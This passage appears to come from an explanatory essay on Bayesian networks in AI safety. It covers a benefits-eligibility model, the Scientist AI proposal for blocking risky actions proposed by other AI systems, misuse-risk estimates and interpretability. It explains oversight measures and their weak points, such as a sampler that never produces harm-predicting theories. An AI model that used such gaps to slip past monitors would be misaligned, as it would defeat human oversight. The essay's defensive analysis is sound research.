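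Leonelli recommends treating the model's reading as uncertain evidence instead of fact. Suppose 5 percent of unemployed applicants have regular income, and the model's reading is four times as likely for an applicant who has regular income as for one who doesn't. The reading then raises the odds of regular income from 5:95 to 20:95, or a probability of about 17 percent. Taking the reading as fact would raise the probability to 100 percent. Leonelli considers deriving factors like this four from a language model's output probabilities an open problem. An agency could estimate them from files with known answers, much as an overseer can measure a monitor's errors.

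The proposal does not yet have a working system. A language model may consistently misread the phrases that indicate a legal condition, and the network's structure would not reveal this. A graph learned from past cases could reflect how officials decided instead of what the law requires. Leonelli also warns that a wrong graph would still produce tidy, consistent records, which people might trust more than an answer alone.

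### Keeping many causal explanations

Nobody has a complete graph of what an AI system's actions might cause. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) therefore proposes Scientist AI, a system that would consider many possible explanations for what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals of its own in the world. It could, for example, estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm, so that the action could be blocked if the risk was too high.

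Scientist AI would weight each theory by how well it predicts the data and how briefly one can state it:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) · 2^(−length in bits)

This is Bayesian structure learning with a prior that favours short descriptions. If two theories fit equally well and one is ten bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight of the other.

The recommender example shows why it helps to keep several theories. Two diagrams fitted the system's old records. In the first, the risk that provocative posts make a moderate user extreme is 50 percent, and in the second it is zero. Weighting them equally gives an estimate of 25 percent, whereas a system that kept only the second diagram would report no risk. But if the second diagram were one bit shorter, it would get twice the weight of the first, and the estimate would fall to 17 percent. The choice of language for stating theories therefore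 matters when the data fit several theories equally well, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) formalises a similar idea. The predictor's theories are structural causal models over yes-or-no variables, and it updates a broad prior over them. The argument for safety assumes that few of these models contain the coordinated mechanisms needed for a difficult, harmful plan. That is plausible for a prior that favours simple models, but it is an assumption about the prior rather than something learned from data.

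Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to sample theories approximately in proportion to their probability, instead of weighing every theory. An overseer would then have to check the sampler too, because a theory that predicts harm would not affect the estimated risk if the sampler never produced it.

### Estimating the risk of misuse

Risk analysts can use Bayesian networks to estimate how much an AI system would help people who misuse it. Suppose 200 groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year, 1 percent succeed without AI, and half would use the system. If it multiplies their chance of success by k, the expected number of successful attacks is

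100 · 0.01 + 100 · 0.01 · k = 1 + k

Without the system, it would be 2. If experts put k anywhere between 2 and 10, the estimate ranges from 3 to 11. (These numbers are invented too.)

The network makes each assumption visible, so a critic can dispute k without rejecting the whole estimate. Analysts can measure a model's score on a test of hacking skill, but they rarely have data on how that score affects real attacks. They usually have to ask experts to estimate this link, and often the number of attackers too. Simulating the network thousands of times shows how the experts' uncertainty affects the result, but not whether their judgement was right. The experts' agreement may also be weak evidence, as with the two alarms, because they share a source of error if they all rely on the same incident report.

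### Is a graph easier to understand than a neural network?

All these uses assume that people can understand the graph. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He argues that a diagram of rain, sprinklers and wet pavements seems clear mainly because of its labels. The mathematics would be the same if the labels were random strings, or if the nodes stood for exercise and sleep. To understand a node, people have to find out what it corresponds to in the world, which is the same problem as finding out what a neuron represents. A familiar label can make matters worse by hiding that nobody has checked what the node corresponds to.

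One reply is that structure is informative even without labels. A system that answers questions by running a known inference algorithm on a Bayesian network can combine information only in certain ways. Discovering that a neural network worked like this would be major progress, even if researchers couldn't interpret the nodes. Using a Bayesian network directly provides that knowledge from the start. A counter-reply is that a neural network is also a circuit whose connections limit which parts can affect one another. The advantage therefore comes from knowing the inference procedure as well as the graph.

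Other commenters think size matters more. A model with five unlabelled parts is easier to understand than one with 5,000, but a model with a trillion parts is hardly easier to understand than one with a quadrillion. One commenter disagrees, pointing to game engines and epidemic simulators, which are too complex for any one person to grasp but still far easier to understand than learned networks. But people designed those models piece by piece and gave each piece a meaning. Wentworth's objection is strongest for large graphs learned from data, where nobody has given the pieces a meaning.

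The benefits network has few nodes, and its designers chose their meanings. Even if the labels were random strings, an auditor could see that the applicant's file affects the decision only through four conditions. But the label "income" does not guarantee that the language model's reading reflects only income. If the applicant's name also influences the reading, it can affect the decision through that node. To check, the auditor would have to change the name in the file and see whether the reading changes.
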